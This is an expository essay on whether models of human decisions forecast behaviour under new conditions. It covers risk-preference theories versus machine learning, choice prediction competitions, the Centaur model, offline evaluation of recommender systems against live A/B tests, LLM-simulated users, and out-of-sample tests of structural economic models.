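Suppose a woman says that 3 dollars for certain would be just as good as a 50% chance of 10 dollars and otherwise nothing. The 3 dollars are her certainty equivalent for the gamble, which pays 5 dollars on average.

Expected utility theory explains the gap by assuming that each further dollar is worth less to her than the one before. In a common version, z dollars have a utility of $z^a$, and she weights each prize's utility by its probability:

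$$3^a = 0.5\times 10^a + 0.5\times 0^a, \qquad a \approx 0.58.$$

The analyst can then use the same formula to forecast her certainty equivalent for another gamble. For a 10% chance of 20 dollars and a 90% chance of 10 dollars, the forecast is 10.87 dollars.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, adds that people may treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. In one version, the larger prize gets the weight

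$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

and the smaller prize gets the rest. If δ is 3/7, she treats a 50% chance as 30%, so the gamble is worth 3 dollars to her even if every dollar counts equally. At even odds γ cancels out of the formula, so her answer reveals nothing about it, but the forecast for the second gamble depends on it. With γ = 1 she treats the 10% chance as 4.5%, and her certainty equivalent is 10.45 dollars. With γ = 0.5 she treats it as 12.5%, and it is 11.25. An analyst needs answers about several different odds before she can use the theory on new gambles.

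### From one group of subjects to another

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues collected certainty equivalents from 44 groups of subjects in 14 published papers. One paper supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country. For each of the 1,892 ordered pairs of groups, they fitted a model to one group's answers and used it, without refitting, to predict the other's.

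The transfer error is the model's typical prediction error in the new group (the root-mean-squared error), in dollars adjusted for purchasing power. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues also divide the transfer error by the lowest error that any of their models achieves when fitted to the new group. A third measure divides the transfer error by the same model's error after it is refitted to the new group, which shows how much the analyst would gain from new data.

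They compared the two theories with two machine-learning methods that assume nothing about preferences. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts gambles into sets using yes-or-no questions and predicts the average answer people gave in each set. Kernel regression predicts from the answers to similar gambles. On held-out answers from the same group, both methods predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though by small margins. On average, cumulative prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

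The order changed when the models moved to another group. The table shows the 5th to 95th percentiles across pairs of groups.

| Model | Transfer error | Relative to the best model fitted to the new group | Relative to the same model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
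| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

These ranges are also forecast intervals for the error in a 45th group, with a coverage probability of at least 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1, or about 81%, if that group comes from the same source as the other 44. The intervals overlap, and the random forest had a lower error than cumulative prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs. But its advantage was rarely large, and in the worst pair its error was about 33 times that of cumulative prospect theory. Expected utility, which has a single parameter and did worst within groups, had the narrowest ranges on both relative measures.

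### New people or new gambles

Andrews and colleagues explain the difference with an example much like the one above. A decision tree that has seen only the answer of 3 dollars predicts 3 dollars for every gamble. If other people face the same gamble and say 4, the tree and expected utility both miss by a dollar. If people face the second gamble, which can't pay less than 10 dollars, and say 11, expected utility misses by 13 cents and the tree by 8 dollars. (The parameter printed in the paper would put the first gamble at about 1.46 dollars instead of 3, but the forecast for the second hardly changes.)

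The groups from the 30 countries provided a test of this explanation, because 29 of them had answered questions about the same 27 gambles and the last about 23 of those. Among these groups, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable for all the methods. The machine-learning methods therefore had trouble with new gambles rather than new people. In three of the 44 groups, every gamble had the same pair of prizes and only the odds varied. After training on one of those three, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of cumulative prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times after training on one of the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one made the forest's errors considerably less variable.

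These are changes in population and gambles, as when an analyst applies a fitted formula in another town. Andrews and colleagues note that the periods before and after a policy change are unlikely to meet their assumption that all groups come from the same source. To calculate an interval for a reform forecast, an analyst would need many earlier forecasts, each paired with its outcome. Andrews and colleagues repeat their main finding in a 2025 revision.

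### Competitions on unseen problems

Andrews and colleagues worked with published answers, whereas entrants in a choice prediction competition submit their models before the organizers release the test data. Pathak and Shi similarly recorded their Boston forecasts in advance. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on the 2018 competition, CPC18. Entrants had data on 210 problems in which people chose repeatedly between two lotteries and, after a while, learned how their choices had turned out. In some problems, people didn't know the odds. The entrants had to predict the choices in 60 further problems.

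The organizers also published a baseline model called BEAST, which had predicted well in a 2015 competition. It assumes that people compare average payoffs and imagine a few possible outcomes, choosing partly to avoid regret. The organizers scored models by the equivalent number of observations. A model with a score of 20 predicts the next person's behavior about as well as the average behavior of 20 other people who faced the same problem.

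Of the 20 models submitted, the winner was a machine-learning model that scored 23.7. Its inputs included BEAST's forecasts and 13 features based on BEAST's assumptions. The runner-up, a purely behavioral model based heavily on BEAST, scored 22.7, a difference well within the noise. The only entry without any behavioral theory scored 15.2 and came 16th. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so machine learning had mostly made small corrections to the theory.

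Plonsky and colleagues then compared BEAST with better-known theories on problems with known odds and no feedback, where BEAST should have had the least advantage. The last column gives the score of a random forest that uses the theory's forecast as an input.

| Theory | Score alone | Score with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, with random choice | 7.24 | 7.57 |
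| Decision by sampling | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, without random choice | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.57 | 3.72 |

Without random choice, prospect theory predicts that everyone will take the lottery with the higher value, and it does about as well as asking one person. With random choice it does much better, but its score is still less than half of BEAST's. The comparison is slightly uneven because only BEAST was also fitted to the problems with feedback or unknown odds.

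All the problems came from a single space of lotteries, so the competition tested new problems of the same kind. This should have been easier for the entry without theory than a move to different kinds of gambles. It probably did badly because 210 problems are few for a flexible method.

A later abstract by Plonsky and colleagues reports that the winning approach, now called BEAST-GB, also beat deep neural networks on large datasets and generalized to other experiments. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), recommends basing predictions on behavioral theory even when data are plentiful and the theory alone does poorly.

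Two other results suggest that weights estimated from one set of gambles may not be stable. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained models on a very large set of risky choices. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, standard theories left much of the variation unexplained even after neural networks had optimized their formulas. A better model mixed several theories, with parameters that depended on details of the gamble such as its largest prize. If that is right, holding a person's weights fixed will cause errors when the prizes change. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found that people chose differently in the 2015 competition data and in choices13k, a much larger collection of gambles. Neural networks trained on each dataset predicted its choices accurately but gave different predictions for the same gambles.

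### Choices that depend on another player

In a game, a person's payoff depends on what someone else does, so a model must account for her beliefs about the other player as well as her tastes. Suppose Ann chooses between Top, which pays 8 dollars if Bob plays Left and nothing if he plays Right, and Bottom, which always pays 3. In one model, she expects Bob to pick at random, so Top is worth 4 dollars on average and she chooses it. In another, she works out which option is better for Bob and expects him to choose it. If that option is Right, she chooses Bottom.

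An experimenter can distinguish these models by changing only Bob's payoffs, so that Left becomes better for him. The first model still predicts Top, while the second predicts that Ann will switch from Bottom to Top. A model that includes only Ann's own payoffs would not predict this switch.

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) analyzed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated games that people played without having learned from earlier rounds. A neural network trained on the data predicted choices better than the leading theories of strategic behavior. Because one procedure generated the games, this is closer to the tests within a single group of subjects, where machine learning also predicted better, than to a transfer test. Plonsky and colleagues tested their method, which combines a theory's forecasts with features based on its assumptions,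 on two older competitions with games in which players move in turn. It beat the theory alone in both competitions, and in one it beat every model submitted.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on a much wider range of tasks. They described 160 psychology experiments in plain language, including over 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. Centaur has no explicit preferences that an analyst could hold fixed, so researchers can test only its forecasts.

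Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment and several whole experiments. The first of these experiments gave a familiar task a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. In the second, participants repeatedly chose among three options with unknown payoffs. The training data included versions with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The third was a logical reasoning test, a type of task they had deliberately left out of the training data. The table shows their scores converted to the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to participants' actual responses.

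| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the familiar experiments. In the three-option task, the specialized model did little better than guessing, which would score 33%. The logical reasoning items came from the US law school admission test, whose questions have five answer choices, so guessing would score 20%. If the experiment kept that format and every response was an answer to one of these items, Centaur did better than Llama but no better than chance. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six more types of task, including moral decisions and economic games, and report that it predicted behavior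 well in all of them.

These results seem to contradict those of Andrews and colleagues, who found that theories transferred better than machine learning. The main difference is probably the variety of the training data. A random forest trained on one group's gambles must extrapolate to the next group's, whereas Centaur was trained on 160 experiments and could also draw on what Llama had learned from text. But that text may include papers about the held-out experiments, so Binz and colleagues can't be sure that those experiments were new to the model.

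### Whether Centaur responds to the task

For most of these scores, Centaur predicted each choice after receiving the participant's earlier choices, which can make prediction easy for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose people choosing between two options repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A rule that ignores the payoffs and assigns 80% probability to the person's last choice would score 61% on the table's measure. That is close to Centaur's results, but the rule would be useless for forecasting what people do when the payoffs change.

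Binz and colleagues ran a harder test in three tasks, letting Centaur continue from its own choices instead of a participant's. In a task with two options, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. This is evidence against the simple repetition rule. However, the training data included at least two of the three tasks, so the test doesn't show how Centaur would behave on its own under new conditions.

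Critics dispute what one can infer about the mind from the scores. Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. They note that its creators first called it a unified model of human cognition but toned down the claim on publication, describing such a model as a first step toward a unified theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that anyone who evaluates a fine-tuned model like Centaur must examine its training data closely.

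For forecasting, whether Centaur's predictions change with the task matters more than whether the model resembles human thinking. A researcher could test this by reversing the instructions, for instance by asking participants to pick the option that pays least, and giving the same text to Centaur and to new participants. A model that mainly continues patterns of past choices would keep predicting the same choices, even though most people would switch.

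Several successors use other data or methods. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists Be.FM, Socrates and HumanLLM, which draw on the behavioral science literature, social surveys and social media, respectively. It also describes GeCCo, in which a language model writes cognitive models as computer code without fine-tuning. The resulting models matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by researchers. Such code can represent a person's goals explicitly, so an analyst could change the payoffs and rerun it, as with a structural model. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers use Centaur as a benchmark, revising an interpretable model of one task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur.

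### Small prizes and short waits

Laboratory experiments allow researchers to run many more tests. Andrews and colleagues could compare almost 1,900 forecasts with outcomes, while McFadden's team could make one such comparison in its BART study. Experimenters also know exactly what they changed, which isn't always true even in field trials.

But experimenters can seldom afford large prizes. With the utility formula $z^{0.58}$, the woman in the example values a 50% chance of any prize at 30% of the prize, so the model forecasts that she would swap a 50% chance of 100,000 dollars for 30,000. If she would actually settle for 15,000, the forecast is double the correct amount, and no number of 10-dollar gambles would reveal the error. People may well become more cautious as stakes rise. One of the 14 papers that Andrews and colleagues used, by Helga Fehr-Duda and colleagues, is about why risk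 aversion, relative to the stakes, grows as the stakes do. In the worst pair of groups, the error was about 22,800 dollars for expected utility and 42,500 for the random forest. Errors that large are possible only with very large prizes, which were presumably hypothetical.

Long delays are equally hard to study. Suppose one person discounts the future by 1% a year and another by 5%. Their valuations of 10 dollars paid tomorrow differ by about a tenth of a cent, which no experiment could detect in their choices. For a dollar paid in 30 years, the first would give up 74 cents today and the second 21. A forecast of how they will respond to a pension reform depends on that larger difference.

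## Recommender systems: logged data against live A/B tests

Companies that run recommender systems can test people's choices on a far larger scale than a laboratory can. A recommender system chooses which films, articles or products to show each person. It usually shows the items that a preference model predicts the person is most likely to click or buy. Engineers fit that model to logs of how users responded to the items that an earlier version of the system displayed.

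Replacing a recommender changes its users' environment, because they can choose only from what is on their screen. Like Boston's school reform, a new recommender adds some options to each person's list and removes others. It may also show items that the old version never showed anyone, so the logs contain no reactions to them.

An A/B test of a new recommender version checks predictions under changed conditions only if engineers made a forecast before the launch. They get that forecast by evaluating the new version offline on the old version's logs. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, calls offline evaluation the dominant method in recommender research and notes that live tests are largely out of reach for academics.

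### Scoring an article that nobody saw

A common offline score is the normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when the items a user clicked are near the top of the list. A clicked item in position *i* scores 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The analyst adds up these scores and divides by the total for a list with every clicked item at the top.

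Suppose a news site showed a reader articles A to E, in that order, and she clicked only on C. She would also have clicked on F, but the old recommender didn't show it. Engineers then compare two new versions, a cautious one that reorders the same five articles and an exploratory one that puts F first.

| Version | Its list | nDCG from the log | nDCG if the log included her reaction to F | Articles she would click |
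|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | A, B, C, D, E | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Cautious | C, A, B, D, E | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Exploratory | F, C, A, B, D | 0.63 | 1.00 | 2 |

The cautious version scores much higher offline. The log has no click on F, and the metric treats an article she never saw like one she saw and ignored. The exploratory version therefore loses points for ranking F, its best recommendation, above C. If the analyst dropped unseen articles from each list before scoring it, both new versions would score 1. That removes the penalty but still gives the exploratory version no credit for F.

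### Reweighting the log

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for the old version's choices if that version chose partly at random and recorded its probabilities. For each display in the log, let x be the user and the context, a the item shown, and r the result, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The estimated click rate of the new version is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\; r_i,$$

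where π is the probability that a version shows item a in context x. Clicks count for more if the new version would show the item more often than the old one did.

Suppose the old version shows a sports story to 80% of visitors and a science story to the other 20%. Of 1,000 visitors, 800 see the sports story and 40 of them click, while 200 see the science story and 20 click, so the overall click rate is 6%. The new version would reverse the proportions, so each click on the sports story gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each click on the science story gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated click rate is (40 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)/1,000 = 9%, which is what the new version would achieve if visitors reacted to each story as before.

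This forecast needs no preference model, because it counts clicks that people made. But if the old version never showed the science story, there would be no clicks on it to reweight. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that the probabilities can also be hard to obtain, because many parts of a large system influence what it displays.

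The estimate becomes very noisy when the two versions differ a lot. If the old version showed the science story to only one visitor in 1,000, each of those displays would have a weight of 800. Among 1,000 visitors, about one would see the story, and the estimate would be 81% if that person clicked and 1% if not. The estimates would still average the correct 9% over many such logs, but the analyst has only one log.

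Lists make this worse. There are about 9 billion ways to fill five slots, in order, from 100 articles. If the new version is ten times as likely as the old one to choose the article in each slot, the whole list has a weight of 10⁵. Weighting each slot separately keeps the weights smaller, but it assumes that a click on one article doesn't depend on the articles beside it, which resembles the IIA assumption.

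Instead of reweighting logged data, analysts can use a preference model to predict users' reactions to every item. According to Zhang and colleagues, such estimates typically have low variance but high bias. A "doubly robust" estimator combines the two methods by reweighting only the model's errors. This helps little with advertisements that get about one click per thousand displays, because even an accurate click rate is almost no help in predicting whether a particular person will click.

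### Clipped weights at Criteo

Analysts can limit the noise by clipping, which lowers every weight above some cap to the cap. With a cap of 2, the estimate for the news site becomes (40 × 0.25 + 20 × 2)/1,000 = 5%, so the new version looks worse than the old one, although it is better. Clipping tends to underrate improvements because it reduces the weight of the items that the new version favors.

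Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) studied this trade-off in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* at Criteo, which places personalized product ads. They wanted to detect improvements of about 1%. In one past A/B test, the noise was small enough for this only with a cap below about 100, while guaranteeing an equally small bias would have taken a cap above 10²³. That guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual bias may have been much smaller, but the analyst can't tell from the log.

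They therefore tried to correct the bias. One common correction divides by the sum of the clipped weights instead of the number of displays. For the news site, the clipped weights add up to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 2 = 600, so the estimate rises to 50/600 = 8.3%, close to the true 9%.

The corrected estimate can still be wrong if clipping affects some users more than others. In an example from the paper, registered customers are 10% of users and bring in 10 each, while the rest bring in 1 each, for an average of 1.9. A new version raises the amount per registered customer to 12, and the average to 2.1. Suppose clipping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others. The corrected estimate is then about 1.8, so the better version appears worse. Correcting each group separately gives the right answer.

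Gilotte and colleagues compared the methods using 39 past A/B tests with a click-based measure and a cap of 100. The ranges in the table run from the 10% to the 90% bootstrap quantile.

| Estimator | Correlation with live results | Versions it approved that did better live | Real improvements it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped weights | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 28% | 64% |
| One correction for all displays | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 47% | 33% |
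| A correction for each group of similar displays | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 53% | 28% |
| A correction for each display | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 56% | 16% |

The finest correction was clearly the most useful, but 44% of the versions it approved did not do better live. With a correlation of 0.49, its forecasts account for about a quarter of the variation in live results. Some of the rest is noise in the A/B tests, because clicks are rare. Gilotte and colleagues care more about missed improvements than about false alarms, since a false alarm wastes one A/B test, while a missed improvement may never reach users. But a rule that approved every new version would miss no improvements either, so the last column means little without the one before it.

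### Offline winners that lost live

Several studies have compared simpler offline scores with live results. In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014), Florent Garcin and colleagues found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst live. This is probably because news sites already display popular stories prominently, so the logs contain many clicks on them, but recommending them adds little for readers who have already seen them. In the live test, a method that profiled readers in real time raised the click-through rate by up to 35% and made visits 2.5 times as long.

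Some of these reversals could arise because the people in the logs differ from those in the live test. *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms* (Stella, Rossetti and Zanker, 2016) ruled out such a difference by using the same participants for both, and the offline ranking of the algorithms still clearly contradicted the live one. *A comparative analysis of offline and online evaluations*, a study of systems that recommend research papers, also found that offline and live results often contradicted each other.

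Offline scores look more reliable in simulation. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and found that offline scores correlated with online performance. However, successive improvements in the offline score brought smaller and smaller gains in online performance, and the ranking of the recommenders depended on how much data they started with. Because simulated users behave as their programmers specify, these results show that offline scores can predict online performance, but not that they do so for real users.

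Bernardi and colleagues reviewed about 150 successful machine-learning applications at the travel site Booking.com and plotted offline gains against business results for pairs of models. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of their paper, includes the lesson that a model's performance is not the same as business performance.

### Selection, proxies and changing users

An offline score can differ from the result of a live test for at least three reasons. The old version of the recommender selected what the logs contain, the score may measure something other than what the company wants, and users may change their behavior in response to the new version.

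Suppose engineers forecast that a new version of a shopping site will raise the click rate from 6% to 9%, and that sales will rise too. If the click rate reaches 9% but sales stay flat, the click forecast was right and clicks were a poor proxy for sales. If the click rate stays at 6% from the first day, selection in the logs is a likely cause. The engineers can check by showing a few users randomly chosen items and repeating the offline evaluation on the data from those users. If the click rate starts at 9% and falls back to 6% over two months, the new version is probably changing how users behave, for instance because they tire of similar products.

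*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) gives an example of a proxy problem from a large experiment on the shopping platform of the German retailer OTTO. The experiment included two offline metrics. Recall@20 is the share of the items a user went on to choose that appear among the top 20 recommendations. OD@20, a new metric, predicted the share of clicks that led to a purchase. When raising one metric meant lowering the other, accepting a lower OD@20 for a higher Recall@20 was the more efficient way to sell more units. Engineers who simply chose the version with the highest OD@20 would therefore probably have sold fewer units. The product of the two metrics was a strong proxy for units sold.

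Forecasts are also less accurate for outcomes that depend more on what users do. Pinterest uses a model to decide when to fetch shopping content for a user. According to *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026), replaying logged traffic offline predicted almost exactly how often the content would appear, which the system itself determines. The replay reliably predicted the direction of the change in clicks, but gave only a trend for measures of whole sessions.

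GitHub found a similarly uneven pattern for Copilot, which chooses code edits to suggest to programmers, though it isn't a recommender in the usual sense. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared metrics from five offline benchmarks with A/B tests on 20 candidates. One benchmark's measure of undesirable suggestions corresponded to how often programmers dismissed suggestions. But the paper did not test these relations on new candidates, and it concludes that they support hypotheses about particular outcomes but don't justify ranking live performance offline.

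Ordinary errors can look like any of the three causes. When LinkedIn rebuilt its feed ranking, engineers scored the same sessions offline and live, and the differences revealed many software bugs. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) also reports that leaving out many of the posts users had ignored, a common way to save computation, inflated an offline accuracy score and weakened its agreement with live results.

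The third cause is the hardest to study, because no log from the old version shows how people behave after weeks with the new one. Old logs couldn't contain the longer visits at swissinfo.ch, for example. A decline in clicks also doesn't prove that tastes have changed. A viewer who has watched five comedies this week may want a drama tonight and still like comedies as much as before, and a preference model that includes recent viewing could predict this. The company could check whether tastes have changed by bringing back the old recommender for some users, much as reopening a bridge tests drivers' preferences.

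### Comparing versions on live users sooner

Zhang and colleagues consider offline evaluation inadequate for choosing which versions of Airbnb's search ranking to A/B test. Offline evaluation takes an hour or two, while an A/B test takes weeks because users book rarely and search for days before booking. Airbnb therefore added an intermediate stage called interleaving. Each user sees a single list that blends the rankings of both versions, and a booking counts for the version that contributed the listing. A coin flip decides which version goes first in each pair of competing listings, so neither gets better positions on average.

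Interleaving mixes the old and new versions' results in one list. In Airbnb's experience, it needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test, and a related method needed as little as a hundredth. Real users see the new version's choices, so selection in old logs is no longer a problem. But a mixed list can't show how people would behave after a month with only the new version, so Airbnb still uses A/B tests for the final decision.

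Propensity weighting can also make live tests more precise. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reweights data from both groups to estimate the difference between two versions. The gain in precision is large when the versions are similar, which also keeps the weights small.

### Language models as simulated users

*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022), a position paper, argued that simulation was a better approach than offline metrics. Since then, researchers have begun to use language models as simulated users, which can react to items that no real user has seen.

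Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, gave each simulated user a personality, a history and a daily schedule. They replayed 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, using only information from before each test, and forecast how many pages users would visit. Their forecasts correlated more closely with the real results than those of the other simulators they tried. In *AlignUSER* (2026), the same group makes a similar claim for another simulator. That paper also uses 55 tests matching this description, so the two papers probably don't provide independent evidence.

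Bougie and colleagues also used their simulator to choose a recommender's settings. In logs collected after deployment, the average viewing ratio was 0.521 with the existing settings, 0.535 with settings chosen by nDCG, and 0.589 with settings chosen by simulation. Unless the platform randomly assigned users to settings, a change in season or in the available items could explain part of the gain.

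Two other projects report how often simulated users correctly predict the direction of a change or the winning design, though for web pages rather than recommendations. In *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), the e-commerce company Shopify had language models browse two designs of each of 50 online shops, with 600 simulated shoppers per shop. The simulation matched the direction of the real change in how often shoppers added products to their carts in 77% of the shops (95% interval 66% to 87%). Versions without detailed shopper profiles or without memory of earlier pages matched it in 42% to 51%.

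Li and colleagues treat about 50% as chance, which is right only if rises and falls are equally common. If the new designs had raised the rate in 70% of the shops, always forecasting a rise would have scored 70%, which is inside the interval. The correlation of 0.55 between simulated and real changes is better evidence, because a constant forecast would not correlate with the outcome. However, the 77% is the highest score among six versions that they compared on the same 50 shops.

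Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gives a much less favorable result, although his company sells such predictions. A language model looked at screenshots of two web pages and picked the winner of a real A/B test. In collections of such tests the new page usually wins, so always picking it scores 75–85%. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

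$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

In one set of 33 tests, the new page won 31 times. The model picked the new page 27 times and was right in 25 of the 33 tests, or 76%. Always picking the new page would have been right 94% of the time. Random picks in the same proportions as the model's would have matched the winner 78% of the time on average, so κ is −0.10.

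| Tests | κ | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 330 tests | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| The 150 with a statistically significant winner | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Significant tests on which the model was confident | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| 33 unanimous picks on tests held out from earlier runs | −0.10 | −0.20 to 0.00 |

The model's confident picks seemed promising until the last, small test, which Dooskin calls inconclusive. A more expensive model did no better. The model's picks matched the recorded winners more often in tests whose results weren't statistically significant, which suggests that its picks reflect web designers' beliefs about what should work. Fifteen human experts agreed with one another fairly often but matched the real outcomes no better than chance.

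Forecasting the size of an effect is even harder. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used past headline tests from the website Upworthy to estimate how phrasing a headline as a question affects its click rate. Among real readers, questions lowered the rate by about 0.12 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, predicted a fall of 0.045 points. Calibrating its answers brought the predicted fall to 0.079 points at best, about two-thirds of the real effect.

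*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) proposes a more modest use, in which simulated users screen candidates and only those that pass go on to a live test. In its experiments, the simulated rankings stayed stable when the researchers changed how much each outcome counted, while estimates from reweighted logs were reliable only when the outcome of interest matched the behavior in the logs. A stable ranking can still be wrong. Dooskin's model made the same pick in all 31 cases that were unanimous in both of two separate runs, but its picks on the held-out tests did no better than chance.

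## How often the tests pass, and how far the count can be trusted

Criteo's engineers could compare their offline forecasts with 39 past A/B tests. Economists test structural models one program at a time, so anyone who wants a pass rate has to piece it together from separate papers. The tables in Todd and Wolpin's review allow a rough count. They list 24 studies that combine a model of behavior with a randomized trial or policy reform. For the 12 marked as validated out of sample, the researchers compared the model's forecasts with evidence they had not used to estimate it.

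### The twelve tests

Ten of the twelve are familiar, from the PROGRESA forecasts to Quebec's welfare reform. Another is a study of Thai village banks. In 2001 the Thai government began giving one million baht, about \$25,000, to each of almost 80,000 villages to set up a bank that lends to households. Kaboski and Townsend (2011) fitted a model of saving, borrowing and investment to five years of data from before the program, then simulated the program by loosening the model's borrowing limits. The model correctly forecast that consumption would rise by more than the million baht. This can happen because easier credit lets even households that don't borrow keep a smaller reserve and spend the difference.

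Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) studied the urban version of Mexico's school subsidy program using an Engel curve, which relates the share of a household's spending that goes to food to its total spending. Better-off families spend a smaller share on food, so the curve forecast that the cash would lower that share, but the share rose. When Angelucci and Attanasio refitted the curve to the recipients after the program began, its weights changed substantially. They suspected this was because the program paid women, while the curve treats a household as a single decision-maker. The weights stayed stable among households headed by single women, which supports their explanation, although a change is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

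The table lists the twelve tests, the review's verdict on each, and the main reason a stricter reader might not count it as a pass.

| Test | Verdict in the review | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| School subsidies, Mexico (PROGRESA) | none given | forecast gain too large for boys |
| School payments, Mexico and Ecuador (Leite and colleagues) | reliable | unclear whether the test group was held out |
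| Teacher pay, India (Duflo and colleagues) | accurate | control group also used to choose the version |
| Food spending, Mexico (Angelucci and Attanasio) | wrong sign for food, too small for high-protein food | |
| Earnings supplement, Canada (Lise and colleagues) | accurate in one province, too high in the other | |
| Welfare rules, Minnesota and Vermont (Choi) | not good in either state | |
| Welfare benefits, Texas (Keane and Wolpin) | plausible | no measure of accuracy |
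| Welfare benefits, Quebec (Hansen and Liu) | correct | estimated effect also used to choose the version |
| Income and child care subsidies, Milwaukee (Rodriguez) | none given | subsidized families used in estimation |
| Housing vouchers, Boston (Galiani and colleagues) | successful | |
| Village banks, Thailand (Kaboski and Townsend) | very close | |
| Pregnancy risk, Mozambique (Miller and colleagues) | close | stated intentions only |

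The number of passes depends heavily on the criterion. In the next table, each row adds a requirement to the row above.

| Requirement | Passes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| No failure or mixed result in the review | 9 |
| A favorable verdict in the review | 7 |
| No sign that the test data helped to fit or choose the model | 4 |
| A verdict on accuracy, measured on actual behavior | 2 |

The second row drops PROGRESA and Milwaukee, and the third drops the Indian teachers, Quebec and the school payments that Leite and colleagues studied. The last row drops Texas and Mozambique, which leaves the Boston vouchers and the Thai banks. These steps involve judgment, and another reader might keep Leite and colleagues, or give PROGRESA half a point because its forecasts for girls were good. But the count falls from nine to two only because the criterion changes, since the forecasts are the same in every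 row.

### Models that skip the test

The other half of the 24 studies had no such test, although all had a trial or a reform to work with. Ten of those twelve fitted the model to both treated and untreated people, which left neither group to forecast. Some researchers had little choice. Attanasio and coauthors (2020) allowed home visits to parents of young children in Colombia to change the model's parameters, and they could not have estimated those changes from the control group alone.

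The review also lists three models of programs that affect people who aren't in them, such as job-search help that lets some unemployed people get jobs that others would have gotten. None had an out-of-sample test. Researchers use such models to forecast what would happen if a government extended a small program to everyone, which the original trial can't show.

The tables also record whether the researchers went on to simulate policies that nobody had tried. They did so with 11 of the 12 untested models and nine of the 12 tested ones. The three exceptions among the tested models are the two failures (Choi, and Angelucci and Attanasio) and the mixed result (Lise and colleagues). Researchers seem to avoid using a model for policy advice after a bad test result, but not when it hasn't been tested. Some of those three studies probably set out only to test a model, which may also explain the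 pattern.

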